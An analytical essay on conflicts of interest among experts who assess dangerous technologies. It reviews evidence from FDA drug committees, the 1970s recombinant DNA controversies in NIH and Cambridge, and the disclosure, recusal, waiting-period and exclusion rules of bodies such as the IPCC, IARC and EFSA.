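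Figures from Joseph Golec and James Cooper show how hard it is to rule out that financial ties change what panels conclude. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reports that committees whose conflicts favoured the drug recommended approval 80 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for committees whose conflicts did not. But the FDA approved 90 per cent of the drugs reviewed by the first group and 74 per cent of those reviewed by the second, so either the agency was following its committees or the first group's drugs were better.

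The true effect may also be larger than the measured one. Eleven of the 21 studies relied entirely on what authors and members had disclosed, and people often leave ties out. Those omissions would put some conflicted experts in the comparison group and shrink the measured difference. Nejstgaard and colleagues concluded that financial conflicts are associated with favourable recommendations, but they rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low on a standard scale.

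### One company or several

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) had enough data to distinguish between kinds of financial tie, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members tied only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour compared with members who had no ties. For members who sat on the sponsor's advisory boards and on no competitor's, the odds were 4.97 times those of members with no ties. *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (The Incidental Economist, 2014) gives the results as probabilities of voting for the sponsor: 52 per cent for members as a whole, 63 per cent for those tied only to the sponsor, and 84 per cent for those who advised only the sponsor.

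Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like members with no ties (odds ratio 1.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance). Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that these members may depend less on any single firm, or may have more expertise or be more sceptical. She also worried that a doctor with ties to only one firm might add a few more to resemble this group.

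A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a gap as large as the one between 1.49 for exclusive ties and 1.16 for multiple ties would often arise by chance, even if both groups favoured companies equally. The advisory board result of 4.97 is much stronger, but the same kind of calculation gives it a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1.6 to 15, and advisory boards and steering committees made up only 14 per cent of the declared interests. A company is also likely to choose advisers who already think well of its drug, so part of their bias may predate the payments.

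### Would the panels have decided differently?

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, recounted the votes at FDA meetings from 2001 to 2004, leaving out every member with a conflict. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over its disclosure rules. The recount did not change the result at any of the 76 meetings with a usable vote, though it made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8.

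The FDA then paid a consultancy to extend the study to 2008 and to include vaccines and medical devices. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) found that leaving out conflicted members would have changed 7 of 139 results, four of them against the product and three in its favour. Six of the seven involved a tied vote. The other was a 2007 vote on the use of FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, in young children. The committee voted 9 to 6 that the benefits would exceed the risks, but without the conflicted members it would have decided the opposite.

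Both studies suggest that conflicts seldom decided the outcome, but there are two reasons for caution. Nearly half of the 139 votes were unanimous, so removing a few members could not have reversed them. A recount also can't remove the influence a member had on how others voted. If a consultant to the sponsor persuades the whole committee, the vote is unanimous and the recount shows no effect. Ackerley and colleagues did check the transcripts for signs that members tied to competitors had persuaded other members, and found none.

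The votes of members with financial conflicts have decided a panel's recommendation at least once. In 2005 an FDA committee considered whether three COX-2 inhibitors, a type of painkiller, were too dangerous to stay on the market. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56 per cent among members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three. The meeting fell outside the period Lurie and colleagues studied, and they would have excluded it anyway because the FDA had classed it as a general meeting rather than a product-specific one.

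Lurie's study and its extension also compared members at the same meeting, who were all judging the same product, so differences between products could not confound the results. Members with ties to the sponsor were not clearly more likely to vote for its product. Members with ties to a competitor voted for the product more often than colleagues without ties. In the larger sample, they cast 95 favourable votes, compared with about 82 expected from their colleagues' voting pattern. The FDA took this as evidence that members vote against their financial interests. Lurie and colleagues suggested instead that a tie to any drug company might reflect a generally favourable attitude to the industry.

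Later work has not settled the matter. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval using the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, conflicted members were less likely to vote for approval. The paper also found that after Congress passed a law that in effect excluded conflicted members, the committees' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval rose, the opposite of what people worried about industry influence would have wanted. The experts with the most ties may also have been the hardest to persuade.

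### People who speak to the panel

*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found mixed results on whether members' financial conflicts were associated with their votes, with some showing no significant association. The results for members of the public who spoke at the meetings were much more consistent. Speakers with financial conflicts were more likely to testify in favour of the drug, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1.

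A newer study found a smaller difference. HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval* reports that 82 per cent of speakers supported approval, and that those who disclosed a conflict were 11 per cent more likely to support it than those who did not. That works out at roughly 87 per cent against 78, or an odds ratio of about 2. Among patients and relatives with experience of the drug, 99 per cent supported approval.

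These figures could arise even if payment changed no one's mind. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown a speaker to the meeting, and a company will naturally fly in patients its drug has helped. Those patients may all be sincere, but the committee still hears from an unrepresentative group. Michael Osterholm had made a similar complaint about the flu researchers who briefed the US biosecurity board.

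Lay members of a panel can also have such ties. FDA committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38 per cent of them, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11 per cent the group's donors included the sponsor. The committees often did not disclose the connection. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether it affected votes. Similar ties could arise in Wilson's proposed treaty body, which would rely on civil society members to speak for the public, because their organisations would also need funding.

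### Interests other than money

For global catastrophic risk, intellectual interests may matter more than money, but there is very little evidence on them. Of the 21 studies that Nejstgaard and colleagues reviewed, only one looked at a non-financial interest. It examined guidelines on whether women in their forties with an average risk of breast cancer should have routine mammograms, which radiologists interpret.

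*Author's specialty and conflicts of interest contribute to conflicting guidelines* (Norris, Burda and colleagues, 2012) identified 12 guidelines on screening mammography. All five that had a radiologist among their authors recommended routine screening, compared with three of the seven that had none. Nejstgaard and colleagues put the relative risk of recommending screening at 2.10, with a confidence interval from 0.92 to 4.77. If having a radiologist among the authors made no difference, there would still be about a 7 per cent chance that all five of those guidelines recommended screening. An earlier report of the same study, *Conflicting guidelines for screening mammography* (Burda, Holmer and colleagues), also found that each additional recent paper on breast disease by a guideline's lead author was associated with about 2.3 times the odds that the guideline recommended screening.

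Radiologists may favour screening because they know its benefits, because they see the cancers it catches, or because it is their work. The last reason is partly financial, since screening helps pay their salaries, but ordinary conflict-of-interest forms would not reveal it. Yee's *Do payouts influence mammography guidelines?* describes a later study in which declared financial conflicts were equally rare among people who wrote cautious guidelines and people who wrote guidelines favouring more screening.

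Better evidence on expertise and bias comes from grant committees. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) studied how reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health judged research proposals. Reviewers were better informed but also more biased about proposals in their own area, and on balance their knowledge at least made up for their bias. But they were deciding which projects to fund, not whether their whole area was too dangerous to continue.

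### What carries over to catastrophic risk?

People's poor insight into their own bias probably extends beyond medicine, since the problem has little to do with drugs. The Incidental Economist describes a survey in which 5 per cent of radiation oncologists thought gifts might affect them, while a third thought gifts would affect their colleagues. In another study, 85 per cent of doctors invited to free symposia at resorts said the trip would not influence them, but their prescriptions of the hosts' drugs then nearly tripled. A virologist or an AI researcher who sincerely reports feeling no pressure may be just as mistaken.

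The size of the effect is harder to generalize, because members of drug committees usually had little at stake. In the period Lurie studied, the FDA automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company. *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?* found that committee meetings had little or no measurable effect on the share prices of the companies concerned, so even a member with shares would rarely have gained much from a vote. An engineer whose employer builds only advanced AI, or a virologist whose laboratory does only the experiments under review, could lose their livelihood over a panel's decision. Predicting their votes from the drug committee results means extrapolating far beyond the stakes anyone has measured. The advisory board figure suggests that members favor a company more when their relationship with it is closer,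 but that figure is based on few people.

Ties to rival companies are also less likely to balance out on a panel judging a dangerous technology than on a drug committee. A drug committee usually judges one company's product, so a member who also works for a competitor has reasons to lean either way. A panel on a dangerous technology may have to judge a whole field. If it concluded that the most powerful AI systems were too dangerous to build, every leading developer would lose. Appointing staff from several rival companies would help stop the panel from favouring one of them, but not from favouring the industry. The drug committee members with ties to competitors who voted for other companies' drugs are a hint that this shared leaning exists.

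The proportion of members with a stake also matters. On average, only about 13 per cent of the participants in Pham-Kanter's meetings had a declared interest. If members voted independently with the probabilities she found, a panel of eleven people without ties would back the sponsor 55 per cent of the time. This would rise to 58 per cent if one of the eleven were tied only to the sponsor, and to 82 per cent if all of them were. Real panel members influence one another, so these numbers are only illustrative. But they show how a lean towards the sponsor that seldom changes a mixed committee's decision could often change the decision of a panel like Brookhaven's, where all four members held grants from the collider's owner.

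Drug committees also have clinical trial results to work from, which limits how much their members' leanings can affect their conclusions. The link between financial ties and conclusions looked strongest in opinion pieces, and Nejstgaard and colleagues suggest this is because opinion writers have more room for interpretation. The confidence interval for that result is too wide to prove it, but if they are right, financial ties should have a larger effect when experts assess a catastrophe that has never happened, because they have no trials and must rely almost entirely on interpretation.

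None of this evidence shows how experts behave when they have a stake in finding a danger. The nearest equivalent on a drug committee is a member with ties only to a competitor. Such a member might gain from a rejection, but researchers found no sign that these members leaned towards rejecting drugs. However, a consulting fee from a competitor is a small incentive compared with a career spent warning about a technology.

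## Who should sit on the panel?

A government choosing a panel on a dangerous technology faces an awkward argument:

1. Only specialists in the technology can judge how it might cause a catastrophe.
2. Those specialists have a stake in the finding.
3. So any panel either has a conflict of interest or doesn't know enough.

Both premises of this argument are too strong, and its conclusion treats a panel as if it were one person. The Brookhaven panel does seem to support the argument, since its four members were leading experts with grants from the collider's owner.

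### Do only the specialists know enough?

Judging whether an engineered bacterium could start an epidemic requires knowing both how to engineer it and how bacteria infect people and spread. In the early 1970s, few people knew both. The microbiologist Norman Zinder recalled that most of the first gene-splicers had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and did not know the usual procedures for protecting themselves from infection, let alone the public (quoted in Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Donald Fredrickson, who became director of NIH in 1975, describes laboratories where researchers sucked up cultures by mouth, with a cotton plug in the pipette for protection. He writes that many molecular biologists had only basic training in handling germs and worried more about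 their competitors than about germs.

A warning from a scientist in a neighbouring field stopped Paul Berg's experiment. Berg's group planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 his student Janet Mertz described the work at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack's objection mainly required knowing where the bacterium lives and what the virus does.

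A panel that lacks relevant expertise can also overestimate a danger. Fredrickson concedes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that molecular biologists wrote most of NIH's first safety guidelines and especially lacked advice from experts on infection. Those experts better understood how unlikely the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic.

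The premise is more plausible in physics. Kent could see that the Brookhaven panel had misread its own risk bound, but judging whether iron nuclei were as good a test as gold required a specialist in strange matter.

### Does every specialist have a stake?

Nearly every specialist has some stake, but its size and direction vary. When Harvard planned a gene-splicing laboratory in 1976, several of its biology professors disagreed with their colleagues and opposed it, and one said he would move his office if the university built it.

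Scientists in adjoining fields usually have less to lose, but they may compete for the same grants. They can also be lenient, as when physicians rated X-rays as less risky than toxicologists did. Retired specialists no longer need a salary or a grant, but they may keep shares, former students and a reputation built on the technology. Their knowledge also goes out of date, which matters little for cosmic-ray physics but a great deal for AI, where an engineer who retired three years ago has never worked on anything like the current systems.

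Risk analysts often have no stake in the technology at all, but they depend on specialists for their assumptions.

Calogero suggested hiring a second team to prove that a collider experiment is dangerous. Specialists would still have interests, but some of those interests would counter the others. The team's members would come from the same field, so they would need protection from colleagues whose project they had attacked, because a few months' fee would not make up for a lost career. Since their job would be to find danger, they should present their case to the panel rather than sit on it.

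### The US recombinant DNA committee

In the 1970s, two American bodies tried different answers to the dilemma, for the same technology and at nearly the same time. NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) began as a body of scientists. It first met immediately after the Asilomar conference, to turn the conference's agreement into rules. In December 1975, after three drafts, the members settled by vote how dangerous each type of experiment was. The chairman telephoned NIH director Donald Fredrickson with the good news and came back dejected, because Fredrickson wanted a public hearing.

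NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency that funded most of the research had an irreconcilable conflict of interest in regulating it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The guidelines also lacked a procedure for amending them, and when the RAC began a revision in January 1977, opponents fought it largely on questions of process. The rules stayed practically frozen for two and a half years.

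Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH, insisted on lay members in 1978. The new committee had 25 members, about a third of them non-scientists, and Califano took over from NIH's director the power to appoint members. Ray Thornton, a former congressman, became chairman. According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg and several other scientists protested that lay people would not understand the issues. Fredrickson had similar doubts.

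The lay members did not stop the research. Revised rules that took effect in January 1979 exempted many experiments, and that September the enlarged committee supported exempting about 85 per cent of the research. By 1981 some Asilomar organisers wanted to abolish the RAC and make the remaining rules voluntary. Thornton and Fredrickson relaxed the rules further but kept the committee, which moved on to human gene therapy. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist, chaired the working group that wrote the standards for judging those experiments. NIH (1996) proposed cutting the committee to 15 members and ending its power to approve individual gene therapy experiments.

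Fredrickson came to support having lay members because under Thornton they helped to calm the political fight. Walters, who served three terms, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that people came to see the committee as representing the range of public opinion. He thinks Asilomar and the RAC together delayed research by two or three years at most. Both men had reason to think well of the RAC, and they praise the reform mainly for winning acceptance, which doesn't show that the committee judged risks more accurately. The first rules had suffered from a shortage of infection specialists, and a former congressman couldn't supply that expertise. But Berg's fear seems to have been misplaced, since a committee that was one-third lay kept relaxing the rules as experiments proved harmless.

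### The citizens' board in Cambridge

Cambridge, Massachusetts, put no gene-splicing researchers on its review board. Harvard planned a laboratory that would operate at P3, the second highest of four containment levels. Biologists who thought this unsafe invited a city councillor to hear the university's internal debate, and a local newspaper took up the story. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had feuded with Harvard for years, held two public hearings. In July 1976 the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments and for a board to review them, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported.

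The city manager, James Sullivan, had to find the members, and he announced and explained his choice in a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He rejected a panel of scientists because scientists were the ones having the dispute, and few people who knew the subject would come to it without a settled view. He was also wary of letting scientists with an interest in the experiments control them. He instead asked residents "from different walks of life" to serve.

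The members included a former mayor, a nun on the staff of a Catholic hospital, a public health nurse and a structural engineer. None had any experience of biological research, according to Cambridge Day, a local news outlet. But one, John Brusch, was a doctor certified in infectious diseases, expertise that NIH's committee of molecular biologists had lacked. Not every member was neutral. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, the historian Scheffler (2025) describes another member, the Tufts University scholar Sheldon Krimsky, as aligned with Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that had raised the alarm about the laboratory.

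The board met twice a week for about four months and ran itself like a jury. *A Controversy On Tape* recounts that members cross-examined experts for and against the research. They could also hire consultants and ask for reports from the universities' safety committees. In January 1977 they recommended that P3 research go ahead under NIH's guidelines, with additions. The most important limited P3 experiments to bacteria bred to survive poorly outside the laboratory. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the council made the recommendations law in February. The city banned P4 work and set up a permanent biohazards committee. It also required the universities' own safety committees to include a representative of the laboratory technicians, according to the National Library of Medicine.

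Scientists on both sides thought the board had done well. George Wald, who opposed the research, said the board had educated itself successfully and "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed. According to Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, his one reservation was that the rule on weakened bacteria was stricter than necessary, and he knew of no other NIH-funded site that had it. David Baltimore, however, complained to the head of academic affairs at MIT that the city forbade experiments NIH allowed. He was probably right that they were safe, given how far NIH later relaxed its own rules. But nobody had the later evidence in 1977, and with the evidence available then, a board of non-specialists reached nearly the same answer as the specialists.

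Part of the reason is that the board already had the experts' answer, and took the containment levels from NIH and the rule on weakened bacteria from a University of Michigan study. The episode is good evidence that lay people can check and tighten a scheme written by experts, but it isn't much evidence of whether they could have devised one. The members thought their main advantage was that they were free of what they called the "empathy factor", a worry that the universities might lose grants or researchers. A board with no such sympathy could also ban things too readily, though this one didn't.

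The board's most original contribution came almost four years later. Biogen, a biotechnology company, wanted to open a laboratory in the city, and in December 1980 its president met the reconvened board. Through its questions, the board learned that many buildings near the site had wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, notorious for leaking into basements. Biogen promised to sterilise its waste before releasing it, but in June 1982 one of its technicians poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company said the organism was harmless. Still, the members had been right to ask about the drains, and a panel of molecular biologists meeting at NIH would probably not have thought of them.

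Cambridge's rules also suited Biogen. One of its executives preferred the city to neighbouring towns because the battle there "has been fought". In Somerville, which had no rules, 200 residents came to question another firm, the Genetics Institute, and it gave up its plans for a laboratory there.

### What each kind of member adds

| Seat | What it adds | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
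| Specialists in the technology | How it works and what will soon be possible | The panel misses a mechanism, or takes an impossible one seriously |
| Scientists from adjoining fields | How the harm would happen and spread | The panel overlooks a hazard or exaggerates it, as the gene-splicers did |
| Experts in risk and decision-making | What a probability does and doesn't support | Members call a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth comfortable |
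| Lawyers and ethicists | Which measures are workable, and who may impose a risk on whom | The panel gives advice nobody can carry out, such as publishing the bird flu papers without their methods |
| Members of the public | Knowledge of ordinary places and workplaces, and no loyalty to the field | Nobody asks about the drains |
| Regional representatives | Conditions in countries that don't build the technology | Safeguards assume hospitals and inspectors that much of the world lacks |

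The case for regional seats is that a global catastrophe would reach every country, while the people building the technology live in only a few. Mayor Vellucci made a similar point at the hearings when he asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how it would feel if the laboratory were going up in Brookline, the dean's home town. The dean admitted to some sympathy with him.

Wilson's treaty body would have most of these seats, but it is less clear whether all its members should vote on the same question. Before the 1978 reform, the RAC reviewed the science and a broader committee advised NIH's director on policy. The reform merged the two reviews so that lay members could question the scientists directly. But it also gave up the separation between assessing a risk and managing it, which the Codex Commission insists on. A mixed panel could let every member question the evidence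 and still record its estimate of the risk before members debate what to do.

### Specialists as witnesses

The Cambridge board questioned specialists and then decided without them. Other bodies give specialists with conflicts of interest a larger role. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the part of the World Health Organization that judges whether chemicals and other exposures cause cancer, admits some of them to its meetings as "Invited Specialists". They contribute their knowledge, but the rules that IARC (2019) attached to one list of participants bar them from chairing the meeting or a subgroup, drafting text that describes or interprets cancer data, or taking part in the evaluation.

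The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, asked the agency to consider experts from all sectors as full members, subject to strict conflict rules, and cited other agencies' advisory committees as a precedent (ACC 2018). The council has an obvious interest, but there is a reasonable argument for its position. A panel that sends the specialists out before it reaches a conclusion may have misunderstood them, and nobody may be left who would notice. One remedy is to let the specialists correct factual errors in a draft, in writing, and to publish the corrections with the panel's replies.

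Scientists who have no vote can still influence the panel, as Osterholm's complaint about the bird flu briefings showed. Cambridge partly addressed this by hearing both sides and pressing them. But according to Cambridge Day, the scientists in favour of the research had both the more polished case and the better data, and a lay panel may not always be able to tell a polished case from good data. A paid critic with time to prepare and access to the same data would help most here. The panel should also choose its own witnesses, because a laboratory or an agency that picks them can decide much of what the members will believe.

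### Filling 15 seats from a field of 200

Who can sit on a panel depends heavily on its rule for conflicts of interest. Suppose 200 people in the world specialize in some new technology, and a panel needs 15 members.

| Specialists | Number | Lenient rule | Moderate rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of companies developing it | 80 | eligible | – | – |
| Academics with current company grants, fees or shares | 50 | eligible | – | – |
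| Academics whose company ties ended over three years ago | 20 | eligible | eligible | – |
| Academics with no company ties, whose own research needs the technology to continue | 35 | eligible | eligible | – |
| Former researchers now paid to campaign against it | 6 | eligible | eligible | – |
| Retired, with no company ties | 9 | eligible | eligible | eligible |
| **Total eligible** | **200** | **200** | **70** | **9** |
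| **Willing to serve, if one in four accepts** | | **50** | **about 17** | **about 2** |

The lenient rule requires only disclosure. It fills the panel easily, but if the members are typical of the field, about ten of the 15 will have current company money, enough to win any vote. The moderate rule bars anyone who has had company money in the past three years. Just enough people qualify to fill the panel, which leaves no room to choose between countries or branches of the subject, and about 12 of the 15 would still have old company ties or research that depends on the technology. The strict rule bars anyone with a stake of any kind, including a stake in finding danger, and fills only two of the 15 seats, both with retired people.

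Much of the difficulty comes from asking for 15 specialists. If specialists take only five seats and other kinds of member take the remaining ten, there are about 17 willing candidates for those five seats under the moderate rule. The organisers can then look for a spread of countries and opinions, and perhaps include one of the retired specialists. The 130 people with current company money can still give evidence. The five specialists would probably have more influence than their votes alone would give them, since the other members would turn to them on technical points, so it would matter that they did not all come from the same circle.

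A panel is harder to fill from a smaller field. If a field had 20 specialists in the same proportions, the moderate rule would leave seven eligible, and perhaps two would accept. The panel would then have to get most of its specialist knowledge from witnesses.

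## How have comparable bodies handled conflicts of interest?

Some panel members will have an interest in what the panel finds, however carefully a government chooses them. Treaty bodies were slow to write rules on such conflicts. In 2000, negotiators of the Rotterdam Convention noted that their chemical review committee might need protection from conflicts of interest, and asked their secretariat to collect the forms and procedures that other conventions' scientific bodies used. The IPCC, then twelve years old, had none, and it went another decade without a policy.

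The tools now available to panels range from a confidential disclosure form to a ban on anyone with a stake, and most panels combine several. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP, 2023) found that existing policies tend to include a definition of a conflict, a list of the people covered and a dedicated group to apply the rules.

### Private disclosure

The mildest tool is a disclosure form that only the panel's managers see. The managers can decide that an interest doesn't matter, ask the member to sell some shares, or look for someone else. Members may disclose more on a form that won't be made public, and experts with complicated finances are easier to recruit.

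In 2010, after critics found errors in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, reviewed the panel's procedures. It recommended a "rigorous" conflict-of-interest policy for everyone directly involved in preparing reports, and the IPCC decided to adopt one in May 2011 (IPCC, 2011). The policy defines a conflict as a current professional, financial or other interest that could "significantly impair the individual's objectivity" or give any person or organisation an unfair advantage. People must also disclose potential conflicts, which are circumstances that could lead a reasonable person to question their objectivity. The IPCC has amended the policy three times without changing this definition of a conflict.

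IPCC authors send their disclosure forms to the leaders of their working group, who can refer hard cases to a conflict-of-interest committee. The committee also reviews the leaders themselves. Under the current rules, the forms stay confidential, and the secretariat destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends.

The IPCC's original conflict-of-interest form asked three yes-or-no questions and drew out little information. According to IPCC (2016), most of the first forms received from candidates in its 2015 leadership elections said "No" three times and nothing else. The chair of the conflict-of-interest committee wrote to governments, the secretariat wrote to the candidates, and the committee checked some answers against CVs. It resolved a few issues and found no conflicts in 87 forms, having found none in 45 forms two years earlier. The committee may have missed conflicts, since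 the IPCC's own review complained that it had worked from "very limited information". The current form is much longer, and asks about patents, expert testimony, speaking fees and who pays for travel.

The IPCC committee that reviews conflict-of-interest forms consists of the organization's elected executive members and two people with legal expertise from UN agencies, so the leaders largely review one another. In 2015 the committee's chair, Hoesung Lee, was also running to lead the IPCC, and stepped aside. Three outside advisers told the committee that members should not review the forms of candidates they were competing against. The IPCC's published procedures still bar members from considering their own cases, but do not mention rivals and no longer provide for outside advisers.

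Secrecy can also damage trust in a panel whose members did nothing wrong. WHO did not name the members of its emergency committee until the 2009 swine flu pandemic was over, saying that it wanted to protect them from pressure. In 2010 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that experts who had worked on WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had taken money from makers of flu drugs, and that WHO had not published those ties. The reporting did not show that the money had changed any decision, but WHO could no longer easily persuade people that it had had no effect.

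### Public disclosure

If a panel publishes its members' declarations of interests, a journalist or a rival scientist can compare them with company records and notice an omission. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, publishes its experts' declarations online.

Publishing disclosures also lets readers disagree with a member's view of what is relevant. *Conflicts of Interest in the Assessment of Chemicals, Waste, and Pollution* (Schäffer, Groh and colleagues, 2023) argues for keeping industry out of a new UN panel on chemicals. The authors declare no competing financial interest but list their outside roles, including two authors' paid work for Sudoc, a company one of them co-founded. They may be right that this creates no conflict, but readers can look up the company and decide for themselves, which they could not do with an IPCC author.

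Disclosure leaves the conflict of interest in place and relies on readers to correct for it, which they do badly. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser, who earned more if the estimate was too high. Advisers who had to reveal this incentive gave more inflated advice than those who did not, and the people they advised did not discount it enough. Perhaps the advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning.

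### Recusal

Recusal works best when an interest is narrow. A member with shares in one pesticide company can leave the room while the panel discusses that company's product, and return for the next item. The difficulty is deciding whether the member should miss the discussion or only the decision. Under CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, a member of the animals or plants committee who has declared an interest may join the discussion but not the decision, and may not chair the meeting for that item. Such a member can still persuade the others before they decide, and, as with the drug committees, nobody could detect that influence by counting votes afterwards.

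A panel that assesses a whole technology has few separate items from which a member could withdraw. If its only question is whether a class of experiments is too dangerous, a virologist who does those experiments would have to withdraw from nearly everything, and could just as well appear as a witness.

Review bodies sometimes ask members to limit their work in a second job. The IPCC found that one of its working group co-chairs also represented her government in climate negotiations. The committee decided that this was not a conflict, but advised her not to negotiate on the topics she handled for the IPCC. It also told the secretariat to seat executive committee members apart from their national delegations when governments met to approve reports. Separate seating can avoid the appearance of a conflict, but the same governments would still have nominated the members.

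### Balancing the members

The IPCC counts only possible material gain as a conflict of interest, so it handles strong views by choosing authors whose views balance each other. A recent dispute shows how much this distinction matters.

The IPCC chose Friederike Otto, a climate scientist at Imperial College London, as one of three coordinating lead authors of a chapter covering extreme weather. Otto co-founded World Weather Attribution, a group that studies whether climate change made particular heatwaves, storms or floods worse. *Climate critics try to discredit IPCC author* (Clark, Schonhardt and Harvey, 2025) reports that lawsuits against oil companies, including one for $51 billion, have cited her work. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. and the advocacy arm of an American oil producers' association said her appointment threatened the IPCC's neutrality. Otto replied that her work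 for the IPCC has nothing to do with litigation.

Nobody in the dispute identified any money Otto would gain from the chapter, so under the IPCC's definition she has at most a strong view, not a conflict of interest. But she has an intellectual interest, because a favourable chapter would raise the standing of a method she helped to develop. The IPCC answers that she has co-authors and that outsiders review several drafts. That is reasonable when hundreds of scientists take part, but it would be a much weaker answer on a panel of four, where the other members might do better to assess her method without her. The oil producers have a larger and more obvious stake than she does, since their industry would pay the damages.

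Balancing a panel also requires someone to decide which views deserve a place. Schäffer and colleagues warn that companies exploit this by demanding a seat for someone whose views are outliers, so that a settled question looks open. Balance doesn't help when all the candidates share an interest, as employees of rival AI companies might.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period, or "cooling-off period", keeps people off a panel for some time after they stop working for industry, on the assumption that loyalty fades once the pay stops. The rules differ widely. The IPCC considers only current interests. For example, a pending job application counts, but the possibility of applying later does not. WHO's standard form covers the past four years. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) adopted a two-year waiting period in 2017, and the EMA has used three years for most interests, with longer restrictions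 on people who led a drug's development.

An engineer who left a company on 1 January 2027 and kept no shares could become an IPCC author the next day. Under a two-year rule she would have to wait until 2029, and under a three-year rule until 2030. A longer wait would probably make her more independent, but her knowledge would be more out of date.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported in 2017 that nearly half of the experts at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had financial conflicts of interest, although the agency had screened all of them. Much of the disagreement was over which interests to count. EFSA compared each expert's interests with the remit of that expert's own panel, whereas the campaigners counted ties to any company the agency regulated. Under EFSA's approach, a scientist who advised a company on sweeteners could still sit on a panel on pesticides,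 even if the company sold both.

Waiting periods also cover only a member's past ties. A member who finishes a reassuring report in March can take a job with the manufacturer in June, and may have hoped for that job while writing the report. Preventing that would require restricting the jobs members can take after they leave, which a panel of unpaid volunteers would find hard to do.

### Exclusion

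Some bodies exclude people with a conflict of interest from the panel altogether. Exclusion is simplest to apply when the rule leaves little to judgement. The *SciCoa Conflict Of Interest Transparency Policy* (2024), from a group of researchers advising on a plastics treaty called the Scientists' Coalition, counts a salary from an industry partner as a conflict, whether or not the money has impaired the person's objectivity. It does the same for a substantial shareholding in a company the Coalition has identified as a conflict. The IPCC's definition requires a judgement about objectivity, and Schäffer and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't make clear whether a gain to an author's employer counts as a gain to the author.

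A review body can hear from experts with conflicts of interest without letting them vote. IARC, WHO's cancer agency, does this with its invited specialists, and it applies the rule to more than industry staff. When IARC assessed the weedkiller glyphosate in 2015, its one invited specialist was a statistician who worked part-time for an environmental group. Defenders of glyphosate still cited the statistician's presence as a sign of bias, so withholding a vote does not always satisfy those who object to an expert's ties.

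Schäffer and colleagues take a narrower view and would exclude only people with financial or political conflicts. They consider research interests and positions in campaign groups legitimate, and say companies bring these up to confuse the issue. They have a point, because a finding can cost a company billions, far more than a professor usually has at stake. But the article's authors include staff of Greenpeace's research laboratories and of an environmental law group, and a rule that covers only industry ties would miss a career built on warning about a danger. A panel could exclude company employees because their stakes are larger and still require campaigners to declare their interests.

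The usual objection to excluding experts with conflicts of interest is that too much expertise is lost. The IPCC allows an exception for an author whose contribution is "unique", provided that the committee thinks it can manage the conflict. The committee must then publish the conflict and its reasons for the exception. This is the only case in which an author's interest must be made public. The rule works if exceptions are rare, but in a field with 20 specialists, almost all of them could claim that their contribution is unique.

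### Outside audit

All these tools depend on the panel's managers applying them honestly, and managers have an interest in finding that their panel is sound. An outside auditor can check whether the tools are applied properly. In 2012 the European Court of Auditors, which examines the EU's spending and management, reviewed four agencies, including EFSA and the EMA, and concluded that none handled conflicts of interest adequately. The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy within a year of the InterAcademy Council's recommendation that it do so.

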